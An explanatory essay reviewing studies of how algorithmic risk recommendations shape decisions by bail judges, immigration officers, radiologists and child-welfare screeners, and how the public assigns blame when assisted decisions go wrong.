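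An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. If judges always saw the recommendation but the public could see it in only a random half of cases, protection from public blame would matter only in that half. Defaults, deference and learning would affect both halves equally. Requiring judges to give a reason for every decision, lenient or harsh, would remove the difference in effort.

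Direct testimony gives the blame explanation some support, as with the Virginia judges who valued a low score as a second opinion. Albright adds two examples of the reverse, where people feared departing from harsh advice. In Milwaukee in 2021, a man released on low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist, talking about software that flags patients as high risk, asked how anyone could "just let them go" after such a warning. These examples show that some professionals think about advice in terms of blame, but not how much of Kentucky's 16 points came from such thinking.

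### The effect on jail, and how long it lasted

The Kentucky law got far fewer people out of jail than the rise in lenient bail suggests. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the reform, found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept reported. But according to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. If judges had always followed the advice, everyone in the group would have got out, a rise of 37 points. Many of the defendants newly spared money bail would presumably have paid it and got out anyway, so the law saved them money and perhaps a few days in a cell.

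The effect also faded. By 2016, more than half of the increase in release without money bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had returned to their old habits. The overall release rate fell below its starting level within a couple of years.

The blame explanation does not easily account for the fading, because the law was still in force and judges could still point to it. Perhaps judges learned that critics blamed them anyway, or perhaps the first rise came partly from deference to a new and well-publicised law and wore off as the publicity did. Kentucky also switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, just after Albright's data end, so the later years involve a different tool. Her estimates describe the first two years of a reform, so a legislature should not rely on them to predict a lasting change in judges' behaviour.

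### Immigration officers lose the option to recommend release

The US government made a change that was nearly the reverse of the Kentucky reform. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed, and a risk tool advises them. The tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when the agency removed the release recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that the share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

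After the change, overrides of detention recommendations rose only slightly. If ICE officers had judged each case for themselves, they would have kept releasing roughly the same people, and most of those releases would have counted as overrides. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials overrode detention recommendations so rarely. The bail judges in the earlier studies overrode about half of the detention recommendations they received.

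After the change to ICE's tool, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against its advice. One might have expected the opposite on the merits, since the people now marked for detention included some whom the old tool would have released. An officer who expects a supervisor to reverse her decision has little reason to make it. This deterrent comes from within the organisation and doesn't depend on reputation with voters, since the public need never hear of the case.

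But obedience explains the ICE result about as well. The Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release recommendation to align the process with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release". Officers and supervisors knew what the administration wanted, and the new software's recommendation to detain reminded them of it in every case. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision carried out through software, and argues that agencies should make such changes openly.

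The study also isolates the effect of the recommendation less cleanly than Albright's does. ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time as it changed the recommendations, and Hausman cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The new tool also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The study does show that officials with little independence detained more people when their tool was altered, and rarely used their power to disagree with its recommendations.

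### A penalty for departing from advice

A recommendation can reduce the penalty a decision maker faces for a mistake made by following it, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky, or increase the penalty for a mistake made by departing from it. The two effects are easily confused. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes the consequences of the second. In its model, the decision maker and the tool's designer want the same thing, except that the decision maker suffers an extra loss whenever she departs from the recommendation and is wrong.

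Suppose a judge counts a needless jailing as 1 unit of harm to her and a failure after release as 4. Without advice, she releases defendants whose risk of failure is at or below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a tool recommends jail, and a failure after she overrides it would be 5 units worse for her, she releases only defendants whose risk is at or below 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent.

When this judge follows the advice, she faces as much blame for a mistake as she would have without the tool. So a strong tendency to follow recommendations, like that of the ICE officers, may mean only that departing from them has become dangerous for the decision maker. It is not evidence that recommendations relieve anyone of blame.

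McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why such a penalty might exist. The first is institutional. Overrides may be audited, or the public may be angry at a judge who ignored a warning. The second is psychological. According to prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, they judge results against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the recommended action becomes the reference point, a mistake made against the advice hurts more, even if nobody else finds out.

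If the penalty for wrongly rejecting a recommendation is public blame, the theory fits harsh recommendations better than Kentucky's lenient ones. A Kentucky judge who rejected a lenient recommendation risked jailing someone needlessly, a mistake hardly anyone notices. For the theory to explain what happened there, the penalty would have to come from the judge's own regret or from officials who tracked overrides.

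The penalty for erring against a recommendation can make a judge disregard what she knows. Suppose the tool recommends jail for 100 defendants and this tells the judge nothing new. From the hearing she can see that 50 of them have a 12 per cent risk of failing if released and the other 50 have a 40 per cent risk. With no penalty, she releases the first 50, of whom 6 fail, and jails the rest, 30 of them needlessly. If each failure counts as 4 units of harm and each needless jailing as 1, the total harm is 54. With the penalty, she jails everybody, including 44 people from the safer group who would have behaved well, and the total rises to 74. The court would have been better off without the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen even when a tool contains useful information, and however its designer sets the threshold. The harm tends to be greatest where cases are hardest to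 predict, because the fear of being wrong against the advice then dominates the decision.

The theory implies that if judges are too reluctant to override recommendations of jail, the designer should have the tool recommend jail less often than it would choose it if deciding alone. McLaughlin and Spiess also propose a "don't know" answer for borderline cases. This gives the judge a little less information, but she can act on her own evidence without having her decision compared to a recommendation. They suggest withholding the score in some cases, because a doctor or judge may treat a high score as a recommendation even if the designer didn't attach one.

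All this assumes that the judge's own priorities were sound. Suppose lawmakers think a failure is three times as bad as a needless jailing, but a judge who fears bad press acts as if it were nine times as bad. She releases only defendants whose risk of failure is below 10 per cent, while the lawmakers want a threshold of 25 per cent. A lenient recommendation that makes her less afraid moves her towards the policy they chose. Albright makes this case for recommendations in general, and Stevenson and Doleac likewise thought that scores might give "political cover" to judges who already wanted to be lenient. Here the recommendation would correct a distortion, whereas in the example of 100 defendants the same influence wasted the judge's knowledge. The effect depends on whether the judge was departing from the advice because of what she knew or because of what she feared.

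### Mistaken guidelines and approaching elections

Two further studies bear on whether blame in particular is what matters. The older one, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012), used clerical errors in Maryland's circuit courts, where court professionals use a worksheet to work out the sentence recommended by advisory guidelines. It found cases in which the recommendation did not match the facts, apparently through simple human error. These errors are unrelated to what the offender deserves or what the judge prefers, so if sentences follow them, the recommendation itself must be having an effect.

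Sentences followed the recommendations in drug and violent cases. For violent offences, judges readily followed recommendations that were too low but appeared to discount those that were too high. This difference did not appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect if recommendations protect judges from blame. Leniency towards a violent offender is the choice a judge is most likely to have to defend in public, so an official recommendation for it protects her most in those cases. She doesn't need that protection to be severe. If judges were simply deferring to the guidelines or treating them as a default, errors should have raised sentences as readily as they lowered them. But judges who thought the guidelines for violent crimes too severe would also have accepted low errors and resisted high ones, even if they weren't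 worried about blame. Judges may also have checked high figures more carefully, because a mistake in that direction keeps someone in prison longer. Bushway and colleagues add that the guidelines had little net effect on time served, because parole boards offset their remaining influence.

The second study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), is by the same economists who studied the mid-Atlantic judges. It examines bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. Misconduct before trial barely changed, so the extra deference brought little benefit to the public.

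The timing counts against several of the rival explanations. A default is as strong before an election as after it, and a judge does not learn more from a score because an election is near. But a bad release becomes more damaging to the judge as the election approaches, especially if an opponent can describe it as ignoring a warning. Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying the consequences of a mistake while the advice stays the same.

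However, a judge who became harsher towards everybody before an election would follow more detention recommendations without paying the tool any more attention. Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that judges do hand down harsher sentences as re-election approaches, with or without an algorithm. A researcher could check for this by looking at defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. If judges also jailed more of them before the election, they were simply being harsh. If they jailed no more of them than usual, the recommendation was probably shaping which risks they were willing to take.

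## Whom do people blame when an assisted decision goes wrong?

A recommendation protects a judge's reputation only if the people who might blame her accept it as an excuse. Kentucky's bail records cannot show whether they would, so researchers describe the same mistake to different groups, varying whether the decision maker had advice, and ask whom they blame.

### The comparisons that matter

Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then injures someone, and the public's blame for her averages 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 if she decided alone. A recommendation to release him gives her reputational cover only if she is blamed less than 60 for following it. If the average is 45, for example, releasing people on advice is safer for her than releasing them unaided. If it is 60 or higher, the advice doesn't protect her, so she must have some other reason if she follows it. The fear of overriding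 a recommendation is justified only if she is blamed more than 60 for releasing him when the recommendation was jail.

Comparing only judges who followed advice with judges who overrode it would not show whether following advice reduces blame or overriding it increases blame.

| What the judge did before the defendant offended | Blame compared with deciding alone |
|---|---|
| Released him without any advice | The baseline |
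| Released him on bad advice, which understated his risk | Lower, if advice gives cover |
| Released him on good advice, which correctly put his risk at 5 per cent | Lower, if advice gives cover |
| Released him against good advice to jail him | Higher, if the fear of overriding is justified |

Outsiders can rarely tell from a single case whether the advice was good or bad. If a tool correctly gives 100 defendants a 5 per cent risk, about five will still offend, and each will look like the tool's error. Most of the experiments describe one case that ended badly, so participants have to guess whether the advice was wrong or the judge was unlucky.

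### A judge and a fatal crash

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran the most direct test. Participants read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to imprison the man.

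Among about 2,800 Americans, those who read that a judge followed an algorithm's advice blamed the judge 9 points more, on a scale of 100, than those who read that the judge decided alone. Blame was 6 points higher than that baseline when the judge rejected the advice. The researchers had predicted that rejecting the advice would increase blame, but they had expected following it to reduce blame. Participants blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. A probation officer's advice had much the same effect as an algorithm's. All these effects were small, and none of the scenarios changed people's willingness to vote for the judge.

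In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. So neither experiment found that using the algorithm protected the judge's reputation. The fear of being blamed for overriding an algorithm has slightly more support, but blame rose at least as much when the judge followed the algorithm, so rejecting it carried no special penalty.

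Following advice may increase blame because people think the decision maker should have exercised more judgement. Participants in the second experiment tended to think this of a judge who followed the algorithm, and those who did blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame, though that is only 1.7 points out of 100. Blame could also lead to the view, since people who already blame a judge may then say that the judge should have thought harder.

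The experiment does not refute Albright's explanation of Kentucky. The advice in the story came from an algorithm or a probation officer, whereas Kentucky's came from elected lawmakers, who can take political responsibility for a policy. The versions with advice also differed in some wording from the version without it, which could matter when effects are this small.

### A radiologist and a missed bleed

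Mock jurors have penalised overrides more clearly. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants found the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality, which is consistent with the fear that overriding an AI brings more blame. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something an AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

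The reaction may be stronger in the radiology case than in the judge's because an AI that reports a bleed is describing something already on the scan, which the radiologist could have found by looking again. An algorithm that recommends prison is predicting what a man will do later, so the judge could not have foreseen the crash by rereading the file.

### Algorithms that discriminate

Advice may have a different effect when the wrong is discrimination, because people then care about motive as well as outcome. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because they got low ratings in the first screening stage. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that an algorithm did. Among 770 people, outrage averaged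 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference. Another group, told that sexist programmers had built the algorithm, were as outraged as people who read about a human.

In a further study, 225 men also found the company less liable for intentional discrimination when the algorithm, rather than the specialist, had rated the women. Their agreement that it was liable averaged 49 out of 100 with the algorithm and 67 with the specialist. The question defined liability as requiring intent, which the algorithm seemed to lack, so the result might not carry over to claims that don't require intent.

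These studies compare an algorithm with a human it replaced, so they do not show how much people blame someone who takes an algorithm's advice. In the story, a committee of executives chose from the applicants the screener had passed, but the researchers asked only about the screener and the company.

*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, a study from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, had participants read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about the same as when a human adviser had contributed. Ozer and colleagues looked for such a reduction but did not find one.

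The two results may be compatible. If a manager rejects women on an algorithm's advice, the advice suggests an explanation other than sexism, so people have less reason to think badly of the manager's motives. Nobody suspected the judge in the drunk-driving story of wanting a pedestrian to die, so there was no bad motive to explain away. On this reading, advice protects people from accusations of prejudice more than from accusations of carelessness. But researchers disagree about whether people see algorithms as less prejudiced. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report the reverse from four studies with 1,252 people, and Bigman worked on both projects.

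### Handing over unpleasant decisions

Delegating a decision is a more drastic way to avoid blame than taking advice on it. In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let another player choose, and people who lost out could pay to punish the others. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the machine?*, summarise this and similar work as showing that people blame whoever carries out a decision rather than whoever delegated it.

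That finding is less reassuring for judges than it sounds, because a judge who signs an order carries out the decision even when a legislature or agency set the thresholds. If people blame whoever performs the final act, advising judges would protect the officials who wrote the advice better than the judges who follow it.

Maasland and Weißmüller tested whether people use algorithms to escape blame. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine being an executive who must predict how well ten employees will perform. In one version the predictions would decide promotions, and in the other, dismissals. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were. If people do use algorithms to escape blame, they should hand over dismissals more often than promotions.

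Only 23 per cent of participants delegated to the algorithm, and the rate was 4 percentage points higher for dismissals. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few participants the true difference could also be as high as about 14 points. Seeing the algorithm make errors in practice rounds had a larger effect, reducing delegation by 15 points. The experiment was also a weak test of blame avoidance, because no real employee lost a job and nobody could hold the decision against the participant.

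Little of this research measures what decision makers feel. Maasland and Weißmüller cite work by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people felt less burdened by responsibility for a choice when they handed it over. An experiment on delegation cannot settle how a judge who receives advice would feel, because she still makes the choice herself. She might feel more responsible if she releases someone despite a warning.

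### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong. This protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her argument starts with how automation divides control. Designers decide what the system will do, managers decide how to maintain it, and the operator mostly watches but keeps formal responsibility. American aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed, because the autopilot met its specification.

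Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described the wider failures but concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

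Her second case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot raised the nose, and the plane lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much later that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

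In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

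Elish accepts that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but she argues that public accounts blamed them more than their share of control justified. The evidence for this is good in each case, but she chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens or whether the operators took more blame than they would have in a plant or plane with less automation. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them, nearly two years after the first.

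In Ozer and colleagues' study, people blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less, which fits Elish's account in one respect. This does not show that the judge absorbed blame belonging to others, because the judge was free to refuse probation and may have deserved that much blame. A better test would keep the advice and the crash the same but vary the judge's control, perhaps by giving one judge an hour with the file and another two minutes. If people blamed both judges equally, the hurried one would be absorbing blame that belonged to whoever set the timetable.

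How researchers measure blame also affects whether they find that an algorithm reduces the blame on a human. Suppose people rate a judge's blame at 60 out of 100 whether or not the judge used an algorithm, and rate the algorithm's blame at 40. By this measure, the algorithm doesn't reduce the judge's blame. If the researchers had instead asked people to divide 100 points among everyone involved, the judge's share would have fallen from 100 without the algorithm to 60 with it. A judge worried about losing an election should care about the first result, while the second is closer to how a court divides damages between defendants.

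### Is anyone responsible?

The operators Elish describes receive blame that partly belongs to other people. Some philosophers worry that with certain machines the blame may belong to nobody. Lima and colleagues trace this idea, called the responsibility gap, to Andreas Matthias. A person is normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If a machine keeps learning after its release, its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour and its users may be unable to control it, in which case neither group meets both conditions.

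One view is that a machine, however complicated, is still a tool, and its behaviour results from the choices of the people who made and used it. Another is that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as some carmakers have promised to do for crashes of their self-driving cars. A third is that the machine itself can be treated as responsible in a limited sense, though critics object that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless.

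Matthias's argument is weak when applied to the tools that most courts use. The Public Safety Assessment applies a fixed formula, and the officials who choose the thresholds can foresee that some of the people recommended for release will offend. Responsibility is still hard to divide, because legislators, designers, managers and judges each contribute a little to any one decision. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands". Each contributor can still be responsible for a part.

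The public still seems to blame people when an AI system causes harm. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, who put a good deal of blame on both the developers and the users of harmful AI systems. Unfairness mainly increased blame for developers, while greater harm mainly increased blame for users. How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming machines made sense.

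A year before these studies, three of the researchers had helped raise the concern that if an algorithm explains its decisions, people may come to see it as an agent with reasons and blame it instead of its makers. In the experiment that tested this, simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the machine, its developers or its users. Openly discriminatory explanations increased blame for the developers and users but not for the machine.

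### Why the results differ

People's beliefs about a tool's accuracy affect how they judge someone who rejects its advice. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* both report that participants in the first radiology experiment judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. According to AJMC (2026), Bernstein's explanation is that people overrate AI, so contradicting it looks worse than it was.

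When a condition is rare, people can easily mistake an AI's overall accuracy for the chance that its warning is correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. An AI flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. It is right about 95 per cent of all scans, but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. A juror who hears "95 per cent accurate" may think the radiologist ignored a near-certain warning, when most such warnings are false alarms. Similarly, if 40 in 100 defendants with a high score would fail on release, a judge who releases one of them against advice will usually cause no harm.

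Blame may also depend on who chose to use the tool. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, people were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human, before they heard of any discrimination (24 against 11 out of 100). After they heard of it, they were about equally angry at both companies. People may therefore resent an official who chooses to use an algorithm but excuse one who is legally required to consult it. That would help reconcile the case of Kentucky's judges with that of the judge in the drunk-driving story, but Ozer and colleagues did not vary who had chosen the tool.

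People seem to blame a human much less when that person could check the advice and visibly did so. For *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people another case of a missed brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants faulted the radiologist who read the scan once and 53 per cent faulted the one who read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

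The doctor made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, judging before seeing the AI's result barely changed accuracy, so a hospital that requires two readings might protect its doctors from lawsuits without preventing harm to many patients. It is also unclear whether a second reading would help a doctor when the AI has missed the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

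Blame also depends on who is assigning it. In Ozer and colleagues' second experiment, people with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm about 33 per cent more than people with the least trust did. They blamed a judge who followed it about 17 per cent less, though that difference could be due to chance. A judge who mostly hears from lawyers and officials may therefore face more blame for overriding a tool, even if the average voter does not react that way.

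Decision makers act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. A survey of the public might show that the Virginia judges who thought a low risk score would protect them from blame were mistaken, but that belief could still have affected their sentences.

### Blame outside the laboratory

Almost all of this evidence concerns fictional mistakes. Participants read a few paragraphs, move a slider and never meet the victim or the judge. In Ozer and colleagues' online samples, 38 per cent of people failed the attention checks in the first experiment and about 60 per cent in the second, and were excluded. Voters are not screened for attention, and they may hear about a case only from a headline or an opponent's advertisement, which might mention the judge but not the algorithm, or mention only that the judge ignored it. Mock jurors also answer alone, without hearing both sides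 and arguing with one another as real jurors do.

Bartling and Fischbacher's players could take real money from each other, but they were punishing an unfair division rather than a mistaken prediction. Elish examined how newspapers and prosecutors responded to real accidents, but did not compare them with similar accidents without automation. Most malpractice claims settle or fail before a jury decides them, so verdicts provide little evidence of how jurors in general treat doctors who reject an AI's findings. The evidence of actual blame in bail cases comes mostly from individual scandals such as the one in Milwaukee, where critics cited the risk assessment against the district attorney. A release that followed the advice and ended just as badly might have caused as much anger, but nobody has counted enough such cases to know.

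## How do child-welfare workers use risk scores?

Hotline screeners, like judges, have the most to fear from mistakes the public notices. But some child-welfare workers seem to use their tools better than many judges do. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, while studies of hotlines have found that workers departed from scores in ways that probably helped children.

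### What the screener sees

Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as defined by state law. Screeners in Allegheny County have discretion only over the remaining reports, most of which allege neglect. These made up 79 per cent of reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

The screener reads the notes from the call and can look up everyone in the household in a county database that covers past child-welfare cases, jail records and other public services. She then runs the tool, which scores each child in the home but shows her only the highest score. She could look up everything the tool uses herself, but the database holds hundreds of items and she may not have time to read them. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

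The first version of the tool predicted both new reports and foster care. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of past cases, and displayed the higher score. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval, much as under the later high-risk protocol.

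Workers took the tool into account when choosing which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families whose correctly calculated score would have triggered the label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool's launch in August 2016. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as its staff could visit.

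### When the software showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores. Its live database queries sometimes returned zero for values that were not zero, including some about a family's history with the agency. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural test of oversight, comparing the displayed score with the score the model should have produced in 11,802 referrals where the screener had a real choice.

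Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those where the label was wrong. They dismissed the other 43 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, even though each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the investigations of wrongly labelled families may have been justified, since a family that should have scored 17 is hardly safer than one that scores 18.

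The contrast was sharper in the middle of the scale. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra visits seem to have been worthwhile, because among the families visited in this range, investigators opened a case for services for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

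Workers were much less successful at correcting overestimates. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families whose score was too high about as often as families whose score was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this surprising and did not test an explanation. One possible explanation is that overestimates are harder to spot. When a score is falsely zero, the file usually contains something alarming, such as an earlier case, that a screener can see. To spot an overestimate, she has to notice that the file contains too little to justify the score, which is difficult if she doesn't know how the model weighs each fact. Fear of blame would also lead her to correct a low score more readily than a high one, even if she noticed both errors equally often.

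These results do not show that anyone realised a score was wrong. A screener who decided from the call and the records alone, without looking at the score, would also investigate families whose scores were too low more often, because those families had more worrying histories. Workers as a group responded to the tool, so not all of them ignored it, but some may have ignored it in these cases.

The researchers could also have exaggerated the workers' success by calculating the correct scores afterward, from records that may have changed since the screening. Suppose an investigator visits a family and finds that the person responsible is a different adult, one with a criminal record. The recalculated score would rise, and the case would look like an underestimate that the screener had caught. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that adults' roles change as cases develop, but think this affected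 the scores less than the false zeros did.

One of their results makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The label may therefore have made little difference to these families, and it is unclear why the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the tool arrived.

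The findings also concern a tool that the county soon replaced. A new version in December 2018 changed the predicted outcome, the data and the display, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Accounts differ on whether the first version made decisions more accurate overall. Rittenhouse and colleagues read the county's commissioned independent evaluation as suggesting that it did, particularly for white children. But the evaluation's summary says that the tool "may have slightly decreased accuracy" on one measure, and Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) called the results somewhat disappointing.

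### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny's records cannot show what screeners would have done with the same family without a score. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

In that county, teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning, hear the full allegation read aloud, look up the family's history and agree on whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that each child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance and a score of 20 a 48 per cent chance. The tool relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not take the new allegation into account. Workers did not have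 to use the score and faced no professional consequences if they didn't, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score went on to average 0.13 injury admissions, 21 per cent fewer than the average of 0.17 for the others. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that would arise by chance just under 5 times in 100. Later reports to the agency and removals from home did not change significantly.

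The 21 per cent fall in injuries comes from the paper's main table, but the abstract gives 29 per cent. The larger figure may be for children referred in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer and for whom they found larger effects. An early draft reported that the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and have dropped those children from the analysis.

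The researchers also had some freedom in choosing what to measure. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, shows that they specified the hospital outcomes in detail in September 2022. That was after the trial had ended but before the records arrived, so they could not have picked outcomes by looking at the results. But they did not commit in advance to the combined index. All six of its components moved in the right direction, which makes it less likely that the choice of index produced the result, though most of the six changes, taken alone, could be due to chance.

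### How a score can help people who do not follow it

The teams did not investigate more families when they had the score, and a child's score had almost no relationship to the chance of an investigation, with or without the tool. An agency that counted every case the teams dismissed despite a high score as an override would have recorded an override rate of roughly 70 per cent and might have concluded that the tool was useless.

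Yet the teams seem to have chosen better when they had seen the score. The children they dismissed later suffered less harm, as measured by the hospital index, though this difference is only marginally significant. When the teams sent investigators, the investigators were 5 percentage points more likely to find an injury, from a baseline of 6 per cent.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes partly support this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the reminder to think about history may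 have mattered more than the number itself, and the trial cannot separate the two.

If this explanation is right, the teams kept real control of their decisions. The score affected what they discussed, but they still had to judge the allegation themselves.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided, because state law requires the county to investigate some children with low scores and forbids it to investigate some with high scores. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated.

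They started with the children whose teams had no score and sorted them by what the team did and what the algorithm would have done. Since the teams' choices were almost unrelated to the score, the four groups would be roughly these:

| Out of every 100 children | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 9 (outcome known) | 21 (assumed to do no worse if dismissed) |
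| Team dismissed | 21 (outcome estimated) | 49 (outcome known) |

The assumption about the 21 children whom only the team investigated favours the algorithm, because it means cancelling their investigations does no harm. For the 21 whom only the algorithm would have investigated, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm. Even so, the algorithm alone did no better than the teams that could see its scores. For realistic values, the teams did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

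This is good evidence against handing decisions to this particular tool. It is weaker evidence about automation in general, because the tool did not have the caller's allegation. A model that could read the allegation would perform better against the team, which would also have less information of its own to add.

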